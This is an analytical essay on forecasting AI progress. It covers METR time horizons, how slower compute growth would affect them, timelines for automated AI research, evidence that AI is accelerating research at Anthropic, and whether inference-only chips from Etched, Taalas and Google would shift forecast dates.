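Part of the fast growth may come from how the horizon is measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of mid-2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, so the trend since 2024 includes most of this easy stretch. Forecasters should leave out this one-time gain in the measurement. But growth stayed fast afterwards, with the horizon doubling about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which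 had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 nine months later.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a METR employee's forecast for the end of 2026, which relied mainly on the long-run trend and soon looked too low. That trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, and the forecaster raised this to 24 in case the faster recent pace continued. Within two and a half months of Opus 4.5, its successor Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Projecting from METR's five-hour estimate for Opus 4.5, the long-run trend gives 6.5 hours for that date and the recent trend gives nine. One noisy measurement can't settle which trend is right, but it is evidence against an immediate return to the long-run rate.

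In November 2026 METR published a further update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot, close to METR's figure for the period since 2023.

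### Test tasks and real research

The new tasks also revealed a weakness that a time horizon does not show. METR asked AI models to design evaluations for its researchers to use, and the researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check each answer, but checking a choice of research direction takes longer.

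In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolated time horizons with data from inside AI companies. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Time horizons estimated from METR's tasks are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. If that gap stayed constant, it would delay any goal by five doublings, or 15 months at the fast pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay.

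OpenAI's figures support both sides, depending on the success rate used. *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026 the estimated success of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Logistic curves through these points put the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, though these figures are rough because they are extrapolated to much shorter tasks. Still, agents can become much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones, and a company that wants to replace its researchers needs reliable agents.

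### How the AI Futures Project turns a trend into a date

To get a date for human-level AI from time horizons, a forecaster must decide how long a horizon is long enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, chose an "Automated Coder" as its first target, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group chose a time horizon for such a system, estimated the effective compute needed to reach it, and projected when effective compute would grow to that level. Its model also accounts for AI speeding up research into better algorithms.

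Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit two serious weaknesses. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling should need less additional compute than the last. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), points out that human-level AI would have an infinite horizon by its definition, because it could do tasks of any length that people can do. The horizon never becomes infinite if the doubling time is constant, but if the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, it becomes infinite after 3.6 years.

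By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues preferred a different measure, coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If AI now doubles an engineer's speed, the next three doublings of that difference raise the uplift to 3, 5 and 9.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecasts sharply earlier, mainly because of a METR study of Anthropic. The group now forecasts the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human research team working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. By November, all of them thought it likely in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development.

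| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Includes further speed-up from AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend the levels of automation at Anthropic | late 2027 | No |
| Extend coding uplift, as staff report it | mid-2028 | No |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI-driven research | 2027 | Yes |
| The group's full model, fitted to METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 | Yes |

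The methods that leave out further speed-up from AI give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Including that speed-up brings the date forward by less than a year and a half. For a goal this close, the assumption that the recent pace will continue matters more than whether the speed-up is included.

### Time horizons if compute grows more slowly

Developers cannot keep raising their budgets at the recent rate, as the end of OpenAI's 2018 compute trend showed. In its original paper, METR expected that limits on compute would somewhat slow the growth of time horizons, and that more work on algorithms would make up part of the loss. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to calculate how large the slowdown would be in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

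In their model, the time horizon Y depends on the compute C used for training and on the efficiency A of the algorithms, multiplied together as effective compute. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use compute E. Ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, so efficiency settles into growing at a fixed multiple of the growth in E:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total compute,

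growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute,

where γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. As long as γ and λ/β stay constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons, and slower progress in algorithms accounts for part of the effect.

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms, so differences between them come mainly from compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizons lay close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute, and Whitfill and colleagues do not regard evidence from two families as decisive.

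The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, in which compute keeps growing at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows.

| Goal | Reliability | Delay from slower compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks | 50% | 2 years |
| One-month tasks | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks | 80% | 7 years |

Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth slows. If growth halves in 2028, a goal expected in 2029 on the old trend would be reached one year late, and one expected in 2033 would be reached five years late. If the flattening in the model families is real, the delays grow, and the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

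Compute for experiments also explains why a more capable model can need a smaller training run. In this forecasting model, a laboratory can use compute to find better algorithms instead of using it for a larger final run. GPT-5, for example, probably used less training compute than OpenAI's older GPT-4.5. This is a good reason not to predict progress from training runs alone, but only weak evidence against predicting it from a laboratory's total compute.

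The acceleration since 2024 is harder to reconcile with the model. If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, a fall in the doubling time from 196 days to 89 requires compute to grow 2.2 times as fast as before. Epoch AI found that training compute for leading language models has grown at a roughly steady 0.70 orders of magnitude a year since 2020. Unless the acceleration comes from METR's choice of tasks, something other than faster growth in compute must explain most of it. The model describes how the old trend would change if budgets grew more slowly, but does little to explain why the new trend is faster.

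Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, not the number of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. They point out that this rules out AI researchers continuing to accelerate progress without more hardware. Allowing for human researchers hardly changes the result. If compute growth halves while OpenAI's staff continues to grow 1.6-fold a year, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding millions of AI researchers would change the result more.

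### Which sources of compute growth can last

How much compute growth will slow depends on which of its sources can keep growing. In an online discussion of what happens after 2028, one participant broke down the compute of the largest training run by hardware efficiency, chip production and the share of chips that one run uses.

| Source of growth | Up to 2028, per year | After 2028, per year |
|---|---|---|
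| Calculation per area of chip | 1.35-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Total area of AI chips produced | 1.65-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Share of these chips in the largest run | 1.5-fold | no growth |
| Compute of the largest run | 3.3-fold | 1.56-fold |
| In orders of magnitude | 0.52 | 0.19 |

The share of chips used in one training run can't exceed 100%, so it can't grow indefinitely. Part of the growth in chip production is also temporary. The participant estimated that AI chips took up only 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced production lines, so their production could grow for a while by displacing other products. After that, it can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. These two limits cause most of the slowdown, and the rest comes from a more cautious estimate for chip design.

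Another participant split the same growth into rising budgets and improving price-performance. Compute was growing 3.55-fold a year, but if budgets stopped rising, only the 1.4-fold annual improvement in price-performance would remain. At 3.55-fold a year, compute grows 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4-fold a year after that, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

The two participants then looked for why their results differed. Falling profit margins on chips could be one reason, but margins made up at most 60% of the cost of a training system, so removing them entirely would save only 2.8 of the 22.5 years. Budgets growing by 10% a year would make a larger difference. Compute would then grow 1.54-fold a year, almost exactly the result in the table, and the next 2,000-fold increase would come in about 2045.

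Both estimates assume that chips keep improving after spending slows. A third participant objected that manufacturers pay for research out of chip sales, so improvement might slow as well. But the participant who started from budgets was wary of subtracting one-time gains from Moore's law, because much of Moore's law probably consists of such gains, as Nvidia's progress did. Another reason was that forecasters call a gain "one-time" when they happen to know its cause.

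### A new training method and an unusually large model

Budget limits lie mostly in the future, but the acceleration since 2024 may already include one-time gains. Many people point to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and developers reinforce whatever led to correct answers. Developers first used little compute for this, so they could increase it much faster than their total budget. If its share of training compute rises from 1% to 50% in two years, that is a 50-fold increase, or 0.85 orders of magnitude a year, on top of the growth in total compute. Such an increase can't happen again, because the share can then at most double. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

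Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked for a jump in time horizon from reinforcement learning and did not find one. He had seen plausible arguments that the horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025. The horizon actually doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically. This rules out a large sudden gain up to then, but not a temporary gain spread over many models, which would look the same as a faster trend.

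METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, measured on the company's own index of abilities (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought the true factor could lie between 1.3 and 3.

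Judging only by the models Anthropic had released, the whole change could be a single jump at Mythos, a new and more capable series of models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi thought this was a valid reading of the public data, but one that Anthropic's unreleased models contradict, because they continue the steeper line. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump at Mythos combined with a faster pace also fits well, with the pace then 1.63 times the earlier one instead of 1.9. This is a small-scale example of Babcock's argument. A forecaster who had extended the 1.9-fold pace should make a modest correction, lengthening the remaining wait by 17%.

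### Does AI research now speed itself up?

METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from the company's use of AI in its own research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that METR thought a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. If METR is right, most of the faster pace should stay in the forecast, and better AI may raise it further.

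The evidence is difficult to check because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most convincing from the public report. METR also warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually low. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant, not as an independent researcher. Naam notes that part of Anthropic's fast progress came from catching up with competitors, and reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR's judgement on compute deserves more weight because it had access to internal data that outside economists lack, although its figure of 80% is still a guess.

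Even if AI has sped up research, the effect might fade. Each improvement in algorithms gives a laboratory more or better AI researchers, but the next improvement is harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues quote estimates for OpenAI. These estimates put λ/β at 0.95 and attribute 67% of the effect of research inputs to labour and the rest to compute for experiments. If AI does the research, its useful labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, and compute stays fixed, then a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of roughly 0.64% (0.95 × 0.67). Because this is below 1%, the feedback weakens with each round, and progress slows unless compute grows.

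The conclusion changes if useful AI labour grows more than in proportion to the efficiency of algorithms, for example because better algorithms make each AI researcher more skilled as well as cheaper to run. On these numbers, the feedback sustains itself if doubling the efficiency of algorithms makes AI labour about three times as productive. No one has measured that ratio well. The calculation also assumes that extra labour can always replace scarce compute, which makes the feedback look more likely to sustain itself.

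Davidson's model, as Lifland and colleagues use it, covers the case in which the feedback sustains itself and leads to superintelligence in about a year. Their own full model gives the earliest date in their table when they fit it to AI accelerating progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The date moves later if they also require a factor of 1.2 in May, because progress then accelerates more slowly than in most runs that reach 1.7. Three months earlier, their most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. An error that large means the model needed revision, but it doesn't show that the revised dates are right. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agreed with earlier dates but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

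### How much to subtract

The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a full working year, starting from Opus 4.5. The last column assumes that compute growth slows after 2028, as in the breakdown by chip production, and that horizon growth slows in proportion.

| Pace of time horizons | Compute keeps growing | Compute slows after 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days | mid-2030 | early 2033 |
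| Every 89 days to the end of 2026, then every 196 | early 2029 | mid-2029 |
| Every 89 days throughout | December 2027 | December 2027 |

The end of rapid budget growth would add two and a half years to a forecast that extends the slow trend, or about four if only price-performance continues to improve. It would add nothing to a forecast that extends the fast trend, because AI would reach the goal before budget growth slowed. But the fast pace may itself be temporary. If it ended in 2026, perhaps because reinforcement learning had no room left to grow, the forecast date would be more than a year later.

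METR's figures for Anthropic show how much the corrections can differ. Suppose AI caused 80% of the increase from the old pace to 1.9 times that pace, and the other 20% is temporary. The lasting pace is then 1.72 times the old one, and the remaining wait is about 10% longer than if the full increase lasted. If the whole increase is temporary, the wait is 90% longer. Better data on chips cannot show which correction is right, because that depends on how much of the research AI is doing, and Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence on that.

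## Inference-only chips, 2024–2026: what a new jump would change

Since 2024 several companies have announced chips designed mainly to run trained language models, and some claim their chips are at least ten times as fast or as cheap as Nvidia's GPUs. If such a claim is true, forecasters face another jump like the one Babcock described in 2016. This one would affect their dates differently, because AI developers now use inference in training and research, and effective compute grows much faster than in the example based on Google's 2016 figures.

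### Why memory limits a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a calculation with the model's parameters, which are usually stored in memory outside the processor. Meta's Llama 70B has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's H200, an H100 with faster memory, reads 4.8 terabytes per second, so it needs about 29 milliseconds to read all the parameters for each token. A single user therefore gets at most 34 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.14 milliseconds, so the chip's multipliers are idle more than 99% of the time.

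Operators reduce this waste by serving many users together, so that the chip reads the parameters once and uses them for everyone's next token. The chip can also process all the tokens of a prompt at once, because they are available in advance. Larger batches make each token cheaper, but every user waits longer for the next one. A chip can therefore be much faster than its competitors for a single user but only slightly cheaper per token, or the reverse.

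### Parameters on the chip

Groq and Cerebras avoid most of the traffic by keeping the parameters in memory on the chip. Cerebras makes one chip from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, it delivers about 1,900 tokens per second to each user of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model would need 12 of these wafers even at four bits per parameter. Cerebras's chip can run any model that fits and can train models too. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, and presented its own Groq 3 inference chip three months later.

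Taalas, a Toronto startup, builds the parameters of a single model into the chip's transistors, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. Its first test chip, the HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B at nearly 17,000 tokens per second for one user. Taalas puts this at 73 times the speed of an H200, at a tenth of the power. Most of that ratio comes from the H200's memory limit. The H200 has to read 16 gigabytes of parameters for every token, which limits it to 300 tokens per second for one user, and Taalas's ratio implies that it reaches 233. But an H200 that serves many users at once produces far more tokens in total, so the 73-fold lead is a poor guide to cost. MPost's *Taalas Launches Custom AI Chip HC1* claims smaller advantages there, with a twentieth of the cost to build and a tenth of the energy.

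All of these figures come from Taalas, and AI Central noted in March 2026 that nobody had published an independent test. AMD, which competes with Nvidia in GPUs, agreed to buy Taalas that August.

Size is the main obstacle. Hardwareluxx's *Taalas HC1* notes that the chip is already about as large as factories can make, although it stores each parameter in only 3 or 6 bits. At 8 billion parameters per chip, a trillion-parameter model would need 125 chips. Taalas's second chip is meant for models of about 20 billion parameters, which would cut the number to about 50.

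### Etched's bet on one architecture

In 2024 Etched announced Sohu, a chip that could run any transformer but no other kind of network. It claimed that eight Sohu chips would replace 160 H100s, a 20-fold gain. Etched calculated that only 3.3% of an H100's transistors multiply matrices, so a chip without the circuits that make a GPU flexible could hold many more multipliers. It compared the change to Bitcoin mining, where dedicated chips made GPUs worthless.

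In the forum discussion *new fast transformer inference asic sohu by etched*, commenters objected that cryptocurrency mining needs hardly any memory, whereas extra multipliers don't speed up a language model while its parameters are still loading from memory. Sohu's memory was reportedly only 1.8 times as fast as the H100's.

Etched had answered this objection with the example of a batch that combines one user's 2,048-token prompt with a single output token for each of 127 other users. Processing the batch requires 304 trillion operations and reading 212 gigabytes from memory. At peak speed, an H200 takes 0.31 seconds for the arithmetic and 0.044 seconds for the reading, so adding multipliers could speed up the batch about sevenfold before memory became the limit. If the GPU reaches only 30% of its peak, as Etched assumed, the possible gain rises to 23-fold.

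The 20-fold claim could therefore be true, but only for long prompts with short answers, and only in comparison with poorly used GPUs. One participant thought it extraordinarily unlikely that GPUs could be limited by arithmetic and still reach only 30% of their peak. Models that write long chains of reasoning also produce much more output than Etched assumed in its example.

Etched has since changed its design. In 2024 it warned that its chips would be useless if another architecture replaced transformers, but by June 2026 Etched (2026) listed Mamba, which is not a transformer, among the models running on its systems. Its multipliers now run at less than half the usual voltage, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*. This alone could reduce switching energy to less than a quarter of the usual level. The system also combines on-chip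 and external memory, according to ServerNews' *Etched заключил контракты на поставку чипов для ИИ-инференса*, so Etched has moved closer to its critics' position on memory.

The investment firm Jane Street installed the first Etched rack in July 2026. It also led Etched's next funding round, so its purchase is weaker evidence of quality than an order from a customer with no stake would be. The performance claims still come from Etched itself.

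### Google's separate chips for training and inference

Google announced two versions of its eighth-generation TPU in April 2026, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. The 8i has three times as much on-chip memory as its predecessor, Ironwood, and twice the bandwidth between chips. Google also rearranged the connections between chips. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) quotes Google's chief technologist, Amin Vahdat, as saying the old network was good at moving large amounts of data but not at delivering it with little delay, which matters more for AI agents.

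This is a milder specialisation than Etched's or Taalas's, because both versions can still run either kind of work. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat claims 80% better performance per dollar for the 8i than for Ironwood, which Google had announced a year earlier. The recent trend of 0.17 orders of magnitude a year should already give an improvement of about 48%, which leaves only a factor of 1.2 for a jump.

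Google promised to make both chips generally available by the end of 2026. In November, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more versions and said that TPUs had nearly 100 customers. The 8i Max puts two chips in one package to handle long inputs, according to *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* (Tom's Hardware).

### What independent tests found

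The best outside measurements are of Ironwood, which does both training and inference. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports tests of Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300. All three chips used 8-bit numbers.

| Measurement | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
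|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens per second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token, with 256 requests at once | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

Ironwood's best result was 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. It was only 5% faster than either chip in that test, and over most of the range it was slower. Most of its advantage comes from a lower hourly cost, which SemiAnalysis estimates with a model. In *TPUv7*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) attribute the lower cost to profit margins. Google buys its chips through Broadcom, which earns much less on them than Nvidia earns on its systems. Savings from lower margins are one-time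 gains, and so is the roughly 30% that they estimate OpenAI saved on its Nvidia hardware because it could threaten to buy TPUs.

Google's engineers helped prepare the software for the test, and the comparison leaves out some of Nvidia's strengths. Nvidia's chips still lead when they use 4-bit numbers, at some loss of quality. Its GB300 racks can also process prompts and generate output on separate chips, which gives them an advantage of about 30% at medium response times. In these measurements, a mature specialised chip ranges from slightly worse than current GPUs to about twice as good per dollar. The measurements don't cover more extreme designs, for which nobody has independently confirmed a tenfold gain.

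### From cheap answers to capable models

The HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B faster than a GPU does, but the model's answers are no better. A chip leads to more capable AI only if developers use the savings for something that improves results.

Inference-only chips can let a model reason for longer before it answers. If tokens cost a tenth as much, the same budget pays for ten times as many. Longer reasoning probably has diminishing returns, as extra hardware did for AlphaGo. Beyond eight GPUs, a tenfold increase in AlphaGo's hardware added about 180 Elo points, less than it gained from a single improvement in its network design.

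Reinforcement learning offers a more direct route, because the model attempts problems by running inference, as AlphaZero did in its practice games. But this training continually updates the model's parameters, so a chip with fixed parameters is nearly useless for it. The HC1 can hold small adjustments in ordinary memory, but not a newly trained model. Etched's and Groq's designs avoid this problem because they load parameters as software.

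Cheap inference also lets a laboratory run more AI agents on research. The estimates for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues quote imply that, if AI did all of the research, ten times as much research labour would eventually make algorithms about 4.3 times as efficient (10 to the power of 0.95 × 0.67). That would add 0.64 orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond the chip's direct effect. Researchers now mostly use AI as an assistant, so the addition would be much smaller. Speed alone helps less, because agents still have to wait for experiments. If waiting takes up half of a project's time, agents that think ten times as fast finish the project only 1.8 times as fast.

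### What a tenfold gain is worth

By Google's 2016 figures, a tenfold gain equalled seven years of progress. Training compute now grows fivefold a year (0.70 orders of magnitude), and algorithms become three times as efficient each year (0.48 orders of magnitude). Effective compute therefore grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold gain now takes 1/1.18 years, or about ten months.

This assumes that the chip makes all the relevant compute ten times cheaper. If half the spending instead goes to training steps the chip cannot perform, the gain depends on whether extra inference can stand in for training. If it can, total compute rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 times its old level. If a laboratory needs both in a fixed proportion, the cost of each unit of work falls to 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 of its old level, so the same budget buys only 1.8 times as much.

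| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude per year | All compute | Half, inference can replace training | Half, fixed proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 figures | 0.14 | 7 years | 5.2 years | 1.8 years |
| Price-performance since 2023 | 0.17 | 5.9 years | 4.4 years | 1.5 years |
| Training compute and algorithms today | 1.18 | 10 months | 7.6 months | 2.6 months |

Reinforcement learning is probably closer to the last column, because developers have to update the model after each round of attempts. Longer reasoning is closer to the second-to-last column, because it can partly make up for a smaller training run.

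Time horizons allow a rough check on the ten-month figure. In the model families that Whitfill and colleagues compared, ten times as much training compute made the time horizon 2.8 times as long, which is about one and a half doublings. That much growth takes about ten months at the pace since 2019 and about four and a half months at the pace since 2024.

### What makes the jump smaller

Etched's chip and Google's 8i still use external high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce. TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* quotes the consultant Larry Carvalho, who expects the shortage to favour any company that uses memory more efficiently. If memory limits how many chips companies can build, a chip that does ten times the arithmetic but needs just as much memory adds little. The HC1 avoids external memory but uses far more silicon per parameter.

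Vahdat describes power as a binding constraint on data centres, alongside the supply of chips. Where power is the limit, a chip's performance per watt matters more than its price. Google claims at most a doubling in performance per watt for its new TPUs, equal to three months of growth at today's rate. New sites also take time to arrange, and Patel and colleagues report that Google often needs up to three years to agree a contract with a new data-centre supplier.

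Inference-only chips arrive late, after Nvidia's own chips have improved. Etched chose its design in 2022 and delivered its first rack in 2026. On Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 offers about 2.6 times the performance per dollar of the H100, so a 20-fold lead over the H100 would be a less than eightfold lead over the GB300. Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, has about 3.3 times the inference output per rack of the Blackwell generation, according to AI Central's *Some Assembly Required*. Its racks are also expensive, so the improvement per dollar is probably smaller.

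Even an excellent chip changes little until companies buy it in large numbers. By June 2026, Etched had signed contracts for just over $1 billion, about a thousandth of the world's yearly capital spending on AI. If its chips provided ten times as much compute per dollar as GPUs, these contracts would raise the compute added in a year by about 1%. Etched plans to reach gigawatt scale in 2027, which would have a much larger effect.

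Models may also change before the chip is ready. Taalas says that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ from one model to the next, and that it can prepare a new design in about two months. Hardwareluxx reports that manufacturing and checking add several more months. Better algorithms make training three times cheaper each year. If they did the same for inference, a chip that starts out ten times cheaper to run than a GPU would be only 3.3 times cheaper than a GPU running a model one year newer, and its advantage would be gone after 2.1 years. Inference costs may fall more slowly than that, so the advantage may last longer, but a hardwired chip suits tasks for which an old model remains good enough.

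Chips fixed to one architecture could slow progress in algorithms. Etched argued that a competitor to the transformer would have to run faster on GPUs than transformers run on Sohu. An architecture that would be better on equal hardware might then fail because no suitable chip exists. If this reduced the yearly gain from algorithms from threefold to 2.5-fold, the loss would be 0.08 orders of magnitude a year. That would cancel a 1.8-fold gain in compute after a little more than three years, and a tenfold gain after 12 or 13. Etched's move to a more flexible chip makes such a slowdown less likely.

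### What forecasters should change

A long-run forecaster should first check whether the estimate already includes the gains from these chips. In 2020, Cotra allowed for a sixfold gain from specialisation. Epoch AI's trend in performance per dollar rises automatically as buyers move to cheaper designs. In an online discussion of custom hardware for transformative AI, one participant was willing to bet that the speedup over other leading companies' hardware would be less than tenfold. If a forecaster expected a fivefold gain and the chips deliver a tenfold one, the estimated date becomes three months earlier at today's growth rates. If budgets and algorithms stayed fixed while the price of compute kept falling, the same twofold difference would make the date 1.8 years earlier.

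The evidence up to late 2026 justifies a smaller shift than that. Ironwood's advantage of up to 50% over the B200 would bring the expected date forward by less than two months even if it applied to all compute, and Epoch AI's trend already includes part of it. The larger claims of Etched and Taalas deserve some weight, but an untested gain with a 20% chance of bringing the date forward by ten months moves the expected date by only two.

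Forecasters who extrapolate from recent AI progress don't yet need to subtract almost any of it to account for Etched's and Taalas's chips. Etched's first customer rack started up in July 2026 and Taalas's HC1 is a test chip, so neither can explain the rapid progress of 2024 and 2025. TPUs contributed to that progress, but Google had already used them for a decade, and their measured advantage over GPUs is small.

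If one of these chips succeeded and added an order of magnitude to effective compute within one year, growth that year would be 2.18 orders instead of 1.18. A forecaster who extrapolated from that rate would later have to lengthen the remaining wait by 85%. The same jump required an eightfold correction in the 2016 example because underlying growth was much slower. If companies took three years to adopt the chip, it would add a third of an order each year, and the correction would fall to 28%. A forecaster could then easily mistake the jump for a faster trend, unless chip buyers published how much of their inference had moved to the new hardware.
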